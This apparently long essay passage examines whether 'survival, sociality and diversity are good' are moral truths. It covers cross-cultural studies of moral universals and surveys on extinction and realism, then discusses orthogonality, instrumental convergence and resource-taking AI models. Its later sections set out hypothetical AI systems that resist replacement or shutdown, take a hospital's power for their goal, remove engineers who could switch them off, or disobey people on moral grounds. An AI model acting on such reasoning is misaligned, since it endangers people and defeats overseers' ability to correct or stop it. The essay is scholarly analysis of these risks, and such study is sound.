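| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 54 |

Only one passage counted against the theory by presenting one of the behaviours as bad. In it, an ethnographer reported that people in Chuuk, Micronesia, admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of others. Curry and colleagues think respect for toughness outweighed respect for property in this case. Seven other passages about Chuuk favour respecting property.

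### Why silence is not approval

No society in the study condemned dividing disputed resources, but the coders found moral judgments about it in only nine of the 60.

If one society in twenty condemned a behaviour, and ethnographers always reported it, the chance that a random sample of 47 societies would include none of the condemning ones is 0.95⁴⁷, or about 9 per cent. The study has evidence about helping family from 47 societies, but evidence about dividing resources from only nine. For a sample of nine, the chance is 0.95⁹, or about 63 per cent. So the study provides fairly good evidence that societies rarely condemn helping family, but very little evidence about dividing resources.

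Curry and colleagues think most of the gaps reflect thin records, because they found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive. That is plausible, but a thin record doesn't show what the missing passages would have contained. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief in 15 cultures, warns that such databases have systematic gaps, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding.

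The coding rules also made it easy to record approval. Coders could count a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. They had no separate code for indifference, though Curry and colleagues say they would have noticed explicit indifference and saw none.

Even a perfect record of each society's rules would leave out people who reject them. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published with the study, mentions utilitarian friends who give kinship no special moral weight, and anarchists who reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues reply that such people are outliers. This is a reasonable defence of a theory about what societies teach, but a single outlier shows that not every agent accepts a value.

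### A word count of 256 societies

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies by having a computer count words. They compiled a list of virtue words and a list of vice words for each of the seven behaviours. The virtue words for family include "clan" and "supermom", and the vice words for property include "bandit" and "carjack". The program then calculated what share of the words in each of 9,653 paragraphs came from the lists.

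The researchers compared the program's results with the human coding for the original 60 societies. The program correctly judged whether a paragraph contained a given value about 80 per cent of the time. But most paragraphs did not contain the value, so most of the program's positive results were wrong. For example, it found 110 of the 138 paragraphs about helping family, but wrongly flagged 469 others. It also detected fairness in 58 per cent of the 60 societies, while the human coders had found it in 15 per cent.

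Alfano and colleagues found similar word frequencies in the original societies and the 196 new ones, and inferred that the seven values are about equally common in both. They acknowledge that a word count cannot distinguish "helping your family is morally good" from "helping your family is morally bad", but consider this a minor problem because nearly all the judgments in the earlier study were favourable. Their study therefore can't independently confirm that no society condemns these behaviours.

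They also read some of the passages themselves and found several apparent counterexamples. One ethnographer wrote that the Navajo had no concept of a moral duty to return a favour, although another described repayment as central to Navajo life. Several societies admired daring thieves. The !Kung of southern Africa did not value fighting or "brave, aggressive masculinity", and their heroes were healers.

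Alfano and colleagues suggest that such cases involve competition between the seven values. This explanation fits the thieves, whom people admired for their courage, but it fits the !Kung less well. The !Kung don't refute the prediction that no society condemns bravery, because attaching no value to a trait is different from condemning it. But they do show that the prediction could be true without bravery in battle being a universally accepted value.

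### Loyalty to one's own group

The coding instructions in the 2019 study counted avenging a relative's death as helping family, and going to war to defend one's group as helping the group. A passage that praised a man for killing his brother's murderer could therefore be evidence that a society values cooperation. The instructions also described respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least".

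Norms of this kind are common. According to earlier research cited by Curry and colleagues, vengeance by a victim's relatives was legitimate in 90 of 168 societies and a moral duty in 38 of them. Loyalty to the local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83 societies, but loyalty to the wider society reached that level in only 60 of 84. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) found that people generally judged a wrong less severely if it had happened far away or long ago.

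In their reply to critics, Curry and colleagues predict that people will see some harm done in conflicts between groups as morally neutral. Such judgments would still be consistent with universal approval of cooperation, because the cooperation is with one's own side.

The agreement is shallower than it looks, because "own" refers to different groups for different people. Two villages fighting over a well may both accept that people should help their own village, but one concludes that its warriors should take the well and the other that its warriors should keep it. If "sociality is good" is a claim about what is good for everyone, accepting it would require each village to see some value in the other's solidarity too, and neither study tested whether people do.

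### Survival and diversity in the record

Survival is not one of the seven values. Caring for children and defending the group protect the lives of relatives and fellow members, but nothing on the list concerns preserving one's own life. Bravery, which is on the list, includes "putting yourself at risk to help others". There are 101 passages in favour of bravery and none against it, which suggests that societies that discuss it often admire people who do not put their own survival first.

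This counts against the idea that people everywhere treat survival as overriding. It is compatible with the claim that survival is pro tanto good, and may even support that claim, since it would be strange to admire people for risking their lives if life were worth nothing.

Bloom suggests a more promising universal rule, one against harm. He expects that in any community, anyone who walks up to a stranger and punches them in the face will have to justify it. Curry and colleagues disagree that a rule against harm is basic, and predict that people will approve of harm that serves cooperation, such as punishment and self-defence. Their study did not code judgments about harm separately, so it can't settle this dispute.

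The evidence for diversity is even weaker. Under the 2019 study's instructions, adopting local conventions counts as helping the group, and Alfano and colleagues list "deviant", "heretical" and "apostasy" among the words for vices against the group. Researchers chose these words, so the lists do not prove that societies condemn people who differ. But a study designed this way will find evidence for conformity more easily than for diversity. The philosopher David Wong, another commentator on the 2019 study, questions whether the seven values leave room for autonomy, which includes the freedom to pursue one's own idea of a worthwhile life.

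*The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* comes closest to supporting the claim that diversity is good. It reports that a society's emphasis on tolerance predicts its members' cooperation better than its emphasis on unselfishness does. If tolerance helps people cooperate, it has instrumental value. But valuing tolerance is not the same as valuing diversity, since people can tolerate a neighbour's religion while wishing everyone shared their own.

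### How bad people think extinction would be

Researchers have surveyed people directly about one kind of survival, that of humanity. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that 78 per cent of 183 Americans considered human extinction bad. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked two American samples and one Chinese sample about extinction within the next 100 years. In each sample, 66 to 70 per cent called it bad, 21 to 27 per cent neither good nor bad, and 7 to 9 per cent good.

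Most people in these samples think humanity's survival is good, but not everyone does, even among online survey respondents in two countries.

Schubert and colleagues also asked members of the public to consider a version of Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. Choosing the second difference, as Parfit did, implies that extinction is uniquely bad. Other participants answered versions of the question with one change.

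| Version of the question | Britain: extinction uniquely bad | United States: extinction uniquely bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants will have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

People are more likely to see extinction as uniquely bad when it happens to zebras than when it happens to humans. Schubert and colleagues think that sympathy for human victims draws attention to the immediate deaths, and 80 per cent of humanity is already an enormous number. Reminding participants about the future told them nothing surprising, yet it roughly doubled the share who found human extinction uniquely bad, so many answers to the basic question may not reflect a considered view. The scenario with a wonderful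 future, by contrast, gave participants a new reason to want humanity to survive. Their response to it fits the narrower claim that humanity's survival is good if people's lives go well.

Wording also affects how important survival seems. When Coleman and colleagues asked whether reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, 63 per cent of one American sample agreed. When a second sample ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Most people seem to treat humanity's survival as one good among several.

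### Whether ordinary people think morality is objective

Some realists argue that people experience morality as a matter of objective truth, and that this gives us some reason to believe it is. Psychologists have tested whether people do experience it that way.

In 2008 Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley told participants that someone disagreed with them about a statement, and asked whether one of the two had to be mistaken. Participants saw moral statements as almost as objective as scientific ones, and much more objective than statements about taste. But their answers depended on the issue. They were much more likely to think there was a correct answer about robbing a bank than about abortion.

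In 2011 a team led by Hagop Sarkissian asked people about moral disagreements and varied who was disagreeing. Participants tended to say that one person had to be wrong when both came from the participants' own culture. They were less inclined to say so when one belonged to an isolated warrior society, and still less when one was an extraterrestrial whose only goal was to increase the number of pentagons in the universe. People who sound as if they believe in universal moral truths may therefore be thinking only of people like themselves.

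In a 2020 study, Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright tried to improve on the earlier questions. Most of their participants denied that there were objective truths about most or all moral issues.

These studies may disagree partly because the questions are hard to understand. Someone who says there is no right answer about abortion could mean that nothing makes any answer true, that nobody knows the answer, that it depends on the circumstances, or that people should respect one another's choices. Lance Bush and David Moss argued in 2020 that most participants do not interpret such questions as researchers intend. If so, we don't yet know how many people are moral realists, and many may have no settled view.

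### What philosophers believe

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 62 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 26 per cent favoured anti-realism, and the rest gave other answers. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, mainly from English-speaking countries, 1,785 completed the survey.

The survey had no questions about the three claims, and a realist could reject all of them. It also did not define realism, so respondents may have had stricter or looser versions in mind.

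Philosophers agree much less about what the moral truth is. When asked about the three main theories of right and wrong, 37 per cent favoured virtue ethics, 32 per cent favoured deontology, which bases morality on duties, and 31 per cent favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Respondents could choose more than one. If exactly one of these theories is correct, at least 63 per cent of respondents did not favour it.

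Bourget and Chalmers think it is unclear whether philosophers tend to converge on the truth, so they do not present their results as a guide to it. The 62 per cent support for realism is a good reason to take the view seriously, but it doesn't make any particular moral claim more likely to be true.

### The argument from disagreement

The error theorist J. L. Mackie thought that disagreement between societies counted against objective values. His argument, published in 1977, was roughly this:

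1. Moral codes differ greatly between societies and periods.
2. The best explanation is that people's moral beliefs reflect their ways of life, rather than more or less accurate perceptions of objective values.
3. Therefore, there are probably no objective values.

Mackie thought that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. He acknowledged that scientists also disagree, but he attributed their disagreement to inadequate evidence and found it implausible to explain moral disagreement the same way.

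One realist reply is that many moral disagreements are really about facts. In a comment on the 2019 study, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cite the Indian norm against killing cows as a moral rule that has nothing to do with cooperation. Curry and colleagues answer that people may object to killing cows because they see them as family, and quote the saying that the cow is "our mother". If that is right, people who eat beef may share the principle that it is wrong to eat family, and disagree only about whether cows are family.

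People can also apply the same principle in different circumstances. A family known to avenge its dead may be safer where there are no police, but where courts work, revenge mostly adds to the killing. Two societies could therefore disagree about revenge even though both are trying to protect their members.

Realists can also attribute moral disagreement to error, especially when people have something to gain. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another, and both then judged how to divide the earnings. The player who had done more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. A realist can say that self-interest distorted someone's view of what was fair. But the players would have behaved the same if there were no truth about fairness and each favoured the rule that paid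 them more, so the experiment does not favour either explanation.

Some disagreements are harder to explain away. Wong points out that Confucius thought a son should not report his father to the authorities for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi thought a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict. They belonged to the same tradition, and more facts would not have settled their disagreement. Wong doubts that every serious conflict of this kind has a single correct answer.

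Such cases are stronger evidence against the claim that one value overrides the others than against the claim that several values are pro tanto good. Confucius and Xunzi could both accept that loyalty to a father counts for something and that theft is wrong, while disagreeing about which matters more. Curry and colleagues had a similar impression from their material, that some societies put family before the group and others put the group first, but that both counted.

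Disagreement alone also can't show that there is no truth. Philosophers disagree about moral realism, and if their disagreement meant that there was no fact of the matter, Mackie's own conclusion would not be a fact either. His argument therefore has to rely on the explanation in its second step. That explanation seems plausible for rules about marriage, but it is less convincing where societies with very different ways of life agree.

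### What agreement is evidence of

It seems fair to count agreement between societies as evidence for moral truth if we count disagreement as evidence against it. This evidence is stronger if the societies reached their views independently.

Suppose we start with even odds that helping one's family is good, and that each society has a 60 per cent chance of judging correctly. If 60 societies judge independently and all approve, the odds that helping family is good are 1.5⁶⁰ to 1, or about 37 billion to 1. If one society formed the judgment and the other 59 inherited it, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. Agreement among AI models trained on much the same text raises the same problem, because their judgments aren't fully independent.

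Neighbouring societies may share ancestors or borrow one another's customs, so their agreement may not be independent evidence. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Curry and colleagues chose a sample designed to reduce it, but they acknowledge that the sample does not remove it. No sample of humans can remove a deeper dependence, because all human societies inherit much of the same psychology. If natural selection would have produced approval of helping kin whether or not helping kin was good, then finding that approval in 60 places is little more evidence that it is good than finding it in one.

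The other explanation is that societies face the same problems. Peoples who had no contact with each other made boats because they all had water to cross. This is good evidence that boats are useful for crossing water, but it doesn't show that crossing water is good. Societies everywhere also have to raise children, share food and stop quarrels from turning into fights, so rules that help with these tasks are likely to appear in most of them. Agreement between societies therefore supports the claim that cooperation is useful to human groups.

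Curry and colleagues go a little further and suggest that moral judgments feel objective because cooperation is an objective reality, and some things promote it "whether we like it or not". This may explain the feeling, and there are facts about what promotes cooperation. But to conclude that cooperation is good, a naturalist still needs a bridge premise, such as "whatever promotes cooperation is good", and the loyal gang of robbers is an obvious objection to it. Curry and colleagues would say that the gang's loyalty is bad because it undermines cooperation on a larger scale. That answer requires us to count the victims' interests, and the many societies that admired raids on their enemies did not count them.

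Anyone who treats agreement as proof must also accept the less welcome views that societies have shared. The evidence for deferring to superiors is about as uniform as the evidence for helping the group, with 133 passages in favour and none against. Bloom says that no culture is morally indifferent to masturbation or homosexuality. For much of recorded history, most large states permitted some form of slavery. Most people who cite agreement in support of sociality would reject at least one of these as a guide to moral truth, and they need a reason other than agreement to do so.

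Agreement is more persuasive when it goes against the interests of those who agree. Slaves have an obvious reason to condemn slavery, but many people who lost money or status when it was abolished came to condemn it too. Approval of loyalty to one's own group is weaker evidence in this respect, because the people who approve of it usually benefit from it.

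## Whether moral truth would make AI systems behave alike

A moral claim can be true even if nobody acts on it, so moral truth may not keep powerful AI systems in check. Some people hope it would. They reason that if "survival is good" is as true as "2 + 2 = 4", every sufficiently intelligent system will learn it, and they will all then behave in much the same way.

For this to happen, six things have to hold:

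1. The claim is true.
2. It is possible to discover that it is true.
3. The AI systems discover it.
4. Believing it gives them some motivation to act on it.
5. That motivation outweighs their other goals.
6. The claim is specific enough to determine what they do.

The truth of the claim establishes only the first of these, though a proof would also establish the second. Each one after the first can fail on its own. There is a true answer to how many dinosaurs were alive on a particular day 100 million years ago, but nobody can discover it. A smoker can know that he ought to stop for his children's sake, and want to, but keep smoking because the craving is stronger. Two doctors who both care only about their patient's health can still recommend opposite treatments.

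Suppose each of the last five conditions has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold. Then the chance that a true claim makes the systems behave alike in this way is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

Writers on AI list fewer requirements. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, names three: moral realism is true, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truth, and any such agent that learns it must act on it. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because philosophers dispute every part of it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, adds that the true moral claims would have to be good for humans. Lu distinguishes a single system's abilities to work out moral principles, to intend to follow them, and to revise them when they conflict.

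### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the idea that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent system could therefore spend its existence counting the grains of sand on a beach or turning everything it can reach into paperclips.

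The thesis has a few exceptions. A very simple mind cannot hold a complicated goal, and a mind whose urgent goal is to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* also excludes goals so complicated that an agent would need twenty years to check what its goal was.

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. Under the weak form, at least one possible design for an intelligent agent produces one that pursues paperclips. Under the strong form, building such an agent is no harder than the goal itself makes it, so a paperclip maximiser doesn't need to be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything.

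Yudkowsky argues for the strong form by imagining aliens who offer humanity a fortune for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would do research, build factories and keep themselves fed. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could make the same plans without the payment. The strong form would be false if such an agent could keep its goal only by failing to notice how pointless paperclips are, and if that failure also made it worse at science or planning.

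Neither version is a claim that such agents are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people for inferring a high chance of hostile AI from the mere possibility of such minds. But the weak form is enough to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee moral behaviour. Anyone who accepts it can still expect most of the systems people actually build to end up with similar values, though this needs a separate argument.

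Armstrong supports the weak form by imagining an "oracle", a system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of any plan. Someone could connect it to a much simpler program that queries it for the plan that yields the most paperclips and carries that plan out. The combined system would be extremely capable, and the program would keep querying the oracle about paperclips however much ethical knowledge the oracle contained. Anyone who denies that this could work would have to claim that nobody can build an oracle, or that every oracle would withhold its answers or give misleading ones.

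The orthogonality thesis is compatible with moral realism because it is about which minds are possible, not which moral claims are true. As Yudkowsky explains, a paperclip maximiser chooses between actions by predicting how many paperclips each would produce, which is a question of fact. It can do this without any beliefs about what is good. If it turned a forest into paperclips, that would not be evidence about whether forests matter.

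Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if moral facts motivated everyone who fully understood them. A system might be superb at planning but lack some ability that full moral understanding requires, or it might have another desire that outweighs its moral motivation. He gives the example of a man, invented by Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be very good at getting what he wants. A realist can likewise call the paperclip maximiser irrational, but this would not make it any less effective.

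### A system that knows the truth and is unmoved

Suppose a company builds a system whose only final goal is to produce as much aluminium as possible. To predict what regulators and the public will do, the system studies moral philosophy until it can answer moral questions as well as any person. Suppose also that human survival is good, and that the system says so. One winter there is too little electricity for both the smelter and a nearby hospital, and the system takes the hospital's share. When an engineer asks whether this is wrong, the system says it is, but keeps taking the electricity because that produces more aluminium.

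Motivational externalists can accept this description. They hold that moral judgments motivate only people who have a relevant desire, as Finlay (2012) puts it in *Metaethics*, and this system has no desire to do what is right. The human equivalent is the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as someone apparently rational and strong-willed who seems to make moral judgments but is completely indifferent to them. Externalists also point to psychopaths and people with depression (Bromwich 2013). A severely depressed man may sincerely believe he ought to visit his sick mother but feel no inclination to go.

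Motivational internalists hold that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation, so they have to describe the smelter differently. They can say that the system knows what people call good, much as an atheist can know which foods a religion forbids, but does not itself judge that survival is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Motivation* attribute to Stephen Darwall a version of internalism on which nobody genuinely judges that they ought to do something unless they are disposed to do it.

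The hospital loses its electricity whether externalism or internalism is true. For an externalist, the fourth condition fails, because the system believes the moral claim but is not motivated to act on it. For an internalist, the third condition fails, because the system never really believes the claim, despite everything else it knows. Internalism is therefore reassuring about intelligent systems only if intelligence guarantees genuine moral judgment as well as knowledge of what people call good.

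Most internalists also claim only that a moral judgment brings *some* motivation. Suppose the system cares about human life, but considers each death only as bad as losing 1,000 tonnes of aluminium. It will still take the electricity whenever it expects to gain more than 1,000 tonnes for each patient who dies.

A much stronger internalism would rule the case out. It holds that whatever is right must motivate every being that understands it. Yudkowsky calls this view "universalist moral internalism" and accepts that, unlike the usual kind of internalism, it contradicts the orthogonality thesis. Its defenders can say that the smelter doesn't truly understand goodness, even though it can predict exactly what philosophers will say about goodness and argue with them on equal terms. If so, nobody can infer from a system's abilities that it has the kind of understanding that would make it behave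 well.

### Why intelligence might lead to morality

The smelter case assumes that the system never uses its knowledge of ethics to question its own goal. Critics of the orthogonality thesis think this assumption is the weak point, because the ability to reason well usually carries over from one subject to another. That is why nobody expects a brilliant biologist to reject evolution, although one could. Müller and Cannon (2021) make a related objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, which is that the standard argument for existential risk from AI relies on two kinds of intelligence. The prediction that superintelligent AI will escape human control assumes general intelligence, but the claim that such an AI could have any goal assumes merely instrumental intelligence. A system with general intelligence could also think about whether its goals were good.

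Häggström replies that a system needs some standard by which to judge a goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers switching to the goal of protecting ecosystems. Its only goal is still paperclips, so it chooses whichever goal would lead to more of them, which is nearly always the one it has. Häggström gives an exception in which a stronger AI threatens to smash the maximiser unless it switches, and promises it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser switches because of the offer, not because ecosystems are valuable. Häggström admits that his reply is slightly circular. It assumes that a system can have a fixed final goal of this kind, which people who think that moral knowledge changes goals would deny.

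Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares moral truth with mathematics. A human, an extraterrestrial and an AI that prove the same theorem correctly all reach the same result. If moral truths are real in the same sense, she sees "a decent chance" that humans and AI systems will come to share values. She does not call it certain, because nobody knows what the true values are or exactly how to discover them. She also separates recognising an obligation from having to fulfil it: nobody can break a physical law, but free agents can break moral ones. So even on her account, two systems could discover the same moral truth and behave differently. (She describes an evolutionary route to shared values too, which does not depend on moral truth.)

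The comparison with mathematics is weak in two other respects. First, systems with very different goals have a reason to learn a theorem about forces in a beam, because it helps them build anything from a bridge to a bunker or a factory. A moral truth is useful mainly to a system that wants to do good, or to predict people who do. Second, someone who denies a theorem contradicts the axioms it follows from, but a false moral view may contain no contradiction. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula who tries to cause as much suffering as possible. Greater intelligence might make such a person more consistent without changing his aim.

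Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, takes Gibbard's objection seriously and offers a more detailed route from intelligence to ethics:

1. Programmers cannot spell out a complicated goal in advance. Even "make paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold any paper.
2. So the system has to learn what its final goal is.
3. It cannot test its final goal against some further goal, because the further goal would then be the final one. Instead it has to look for the version that fits best with everything else it believes and wants.
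4. Its goals must also fit together over time, so it has to consider those of its future selves.
5. Since software can split and duplicate, there is no sharp line between a system's future selves and its descendants, or between its past selves and the people who designed it.
6. So it has to consider its designers' goals and, by the same reasoning, everyone else's.
7. Making all these goals fit together is ethical reasoning.

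Petersen supports the fourth step with Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. But she knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen thinks that someone whose aims conflict this much over time hardly counts as one agent.

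The sixth step is the least convincing. A woman whose parents raised her to run the family farm can know exactly what they wanted, admit that they made her who she is, and still become a musician without inconsistency. A system could likewise know why its designers wanted paperclips without wanting them itself. Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligent systems will automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent. He also makes an exception for any system whose goal is simple enough to specify completely in advance.

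Petersen's argument may work without any moral claim being true for every agent. In it, the system becomes ethical by reconciling the goals of the beings connected to it, so the same reasoning could give different results on a planet whose inhabitants had different goals. Conflicting goals can also be reconciled in several ways. If Ann wants to preserve a meadow and Bob wants to build on it, one system might divide the land, while another might give Bob the meadow and pay Ann to restore a larger one elsewhere.

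Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they learn from human writing and pick up human values along with human knowledge. Heylighen adds that an intelligence without such values could not tell which of countless possibilities were worth considering. This may describe current models well, but it doesn't show that other designs are impossible or that models learn moral *truths*. If almost everything people had written approved of slavery, models could have absorbed that approval just as easily.

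Häggström, developing a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures a system's goal as moving when the system revises it. Under the orthogonality thesis, the goal could settle almost anywhere, and under the Tall Order, only at the true morality. An intermediate possibility is that there might be a few places where goals settle, like lakes that collect rain from different sides of a mountain range. Two systems that started on the same side would then end up with similar values, whether or not those values were true.

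### Whether people would follow the truth

People, like AI systems, would have to accept a moral truth and be motivated to act on it, even if they could ask a superintelligent adviser what is good. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think it unlikely, even in fairly favourable conditions, that most people with power would come to hold accurate views about the good and be motivated to promote it.

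Much of their argument depends on what people want when they want to do good. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes this is best. If she learned that something else was better, she might switch, because she wants to do whatever is best. Or she might carry on, because she cares specifically about helping the poor. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that most people today are more like the Alice who carries on. Most want more of the particular things they like, and few act as though they were deeply ignorant about morality and eager to learn.

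The two authors think that moral realism makes agreement in belief more likely but may make people less willing to act. If morality is independent of what people want, it could be very strange and demanding. If internalism is true, people may avoid learning moral truths that would move them to act against their interests, just as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. If externalism is true, they may accept the truth but not act on it, as many people already do with charity.

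If moral realism is false, MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason to expect agreement. They think today's agreement about health and wealth may not last, because moral reflection could widen small differences. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but they can be far apart after a hundred miles.

Developers could try to build a system like the first Alice, one that wants to do whatever is good and changes its plans as it learns more. Moral truth would then strongly influence its behaviour. But that motivation would come from the developers, who would have to succeed in giving it to every system.

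### Three systems that accept "survival is good"

Suppose that the first five conditions hold. Three AI systems know that survival is good, and nothing matters more to them. The first applies the claim to itself, the second to humanity and the third to life on Earth as a whole.

| Situation | Applied to itself | Applied to humanity | Applied to the biosphere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A drought leaves enough water for only one use | Cools the data centre it runs on | Supplies a city | Refills a river whose species live nowhere else |
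| Engineers want to replace the system | Resists | Agrees if the replacement would protect people better | Agrees if the replacement would protect living things better |
| A dam is about to burst and would destroy the data centre, the city and the river | Repairs the dam | Repairs the dam | Repairs the dam |

The three systems behave alike when one action serves all three kinds of survival, as it does at the dam. Otherwise they can fight over the same water, even though all three accept the sentence "survival is good".

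Even if every AI system took "survival is good" to mean that its own survival comes first, the systems would compete if only one data centre still had power. "Its own survival" is also unclear for software that can copy itself. Bostrom suggests that survival for such software might mainly mean that its goals continue. One system could therefore accept deletion as long as a successor kept its goals, while another tried to keep a particular machine running.

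Two AI systems that agree humanity's survival is good can still choose differently. Suppose a government can either save a million people from a disease or reduce the risk of human extinction by one in 10,000. With about 8 billion people alive, the second option saves 800,000 of them on average. A system that counts only people alive today will choose to fight the disease. A system that also counts future generations, as Parfit did, may choose to reduce the extinction risk.

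Even if all three systems accepted that every kind of survival is pro tanto good, they could still disagree about how many river species are worth one human life. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such unsettled details "free parameters". They argue that even two convinced utilitarians might want very different futures, because they could disagree about what well-being is and which kinds of mind produce it most efficiently. Similarly, "sociality is good" leaves open whether an AI should seek the company of people or of other AI systems, and "diversity is good" leaves open whether to protect old languages or create new kinds of mind.

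### If the truth does not favour humans

A moral truth could be specific enough to make every AI system behave alike and still be bad for people. Hendrycks illustrates this with well-known moral theories. A powerful utilitarian AI might conclude that humans use too much space and energy, and that replacing them with digital minds would produce more pleasure. An AI that followed Kant would not kill or lie to people, but might do little to help them live well. John Rawls proposed choosing the rules of society without knowing one's own position in it. An AI that used his method might leave humans out of the agreement, much as people leave out cows.

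The three claims carry similar risks. If the survival of the biosphere is what matters, a much smaller human population might be better. If diversity matters most, an AI might give most of the Earth's resources to new kinds of mind.

AI systems that discovered the moral truth might also refuse to obey people. Sekatskaya argues that if an AI is a genuine moral agent and finds that its instructions conflict with objective morality, it has a duty to disobey. A moral realist can hardly object to this in principle. But people would have to decide whether the system had found a moral truth or made a mistake, and a mistaken system might be just as confident and persuasive.

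Häggström discusses an extreme case from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If the true morality were to maximise pleasure, an AI that acted on it would turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from the most efficient arrangement, so the AI would convert them too. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and hedonium fills the rest of the accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies. But an AI that always did what this morality required would reject the compromise, because the Milky Way could be turned into hedonium as well. People could secure the compromise only if knowing the moral truth did not compel the AI to act on it.

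## How AI systems could converge without moral truth

AI systems with different goals might behave alike because the same means serve many goals. A system that counts grains of sand and one that makes paperclips both need electricity, and neither can pursue its goal if somebody switches it off. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most highly capable systems would therefore try to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and gather resources. In 2012 Bostrom developed this into the idea of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same means.

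If they are right, something close to "survival is good" could guide nearly every AI system without being a moral truth. There are similar arguments for sociality and, less convincingly, for diversity.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to survive

Suppose a system makes paperclips and wants there to be as many as possible. If engineers switch it off, it will make no more, so it has a reason to stop them. It doesn't need to fear death or value its own existence.

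This is the conditional proof that survival is useful to any agent that must stay alive to reach its goal. Omohundro adds that the condition probably holds for most goals. It does not hold for all of them. If the engineers plan to replace the system with one that makes 2,000 paperclips a day, the system should help them. A system that only has to finish one calculation has little reason to keep running afterwards, except perhaps to check the answer.

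The argument gives each agent a reason to preserve itself, but not to preserve anyone else. The paperclip system has a reason to keep its engineers alive only while it needs them for repairs. Once it can repair itself, it has a reason to remove them if they might still switch it off.

### A model of agents that take what they can use

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. Their model makes four main assumptions:

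- The world consists of separate regions, which affect each other only through the resources an agent gains or spends in them.
- The agent acts in every region at each step, and its resources determine which actions it can take.
- It gives the final state of each region a score and adds up the scores.
- It always finds the strategy with the highest total.

The agent is indifferent to a region if its score there is the same whatever happens. Suppose it can take resources from such a region without any lasting loss, and can use them to do better elsewhere than it otherwise could. The main theorem is that every best strategy then takes resources from that region, because a strategy that leaves the region alone scores no better there and scores worse elsewhere.

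In their example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently scrambles that bit, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region that reads 000 and not about one that reads 101. If it leaves the second region alone, the best it can do is burn one 0 to turn another into a 1, for a score of 1. If it burns all three bits in the second region, it can turn all three 0s in the first into 1s, for a score of 3.

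The agent would still burn all three bits if it cared a little about the second region, valuing each 1 there at a tenth of a 1 in the first. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved more generally that the agent takes resources from a region whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there. They ask readers to imagine that humans live in the region the agent doesn't care about.

The theorems are about taking resources, not staying alive. In the model, the agent is outside its world, so nothing can damage it unless the modeller adds a rule that certain events leave it with no available actions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this way of representing death crude. They also acknowledge that no real system can always find the best strategy, though they expect a sufficiently capable one to take the same resources if it can work out how.

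### Can a universal means become a moral end?

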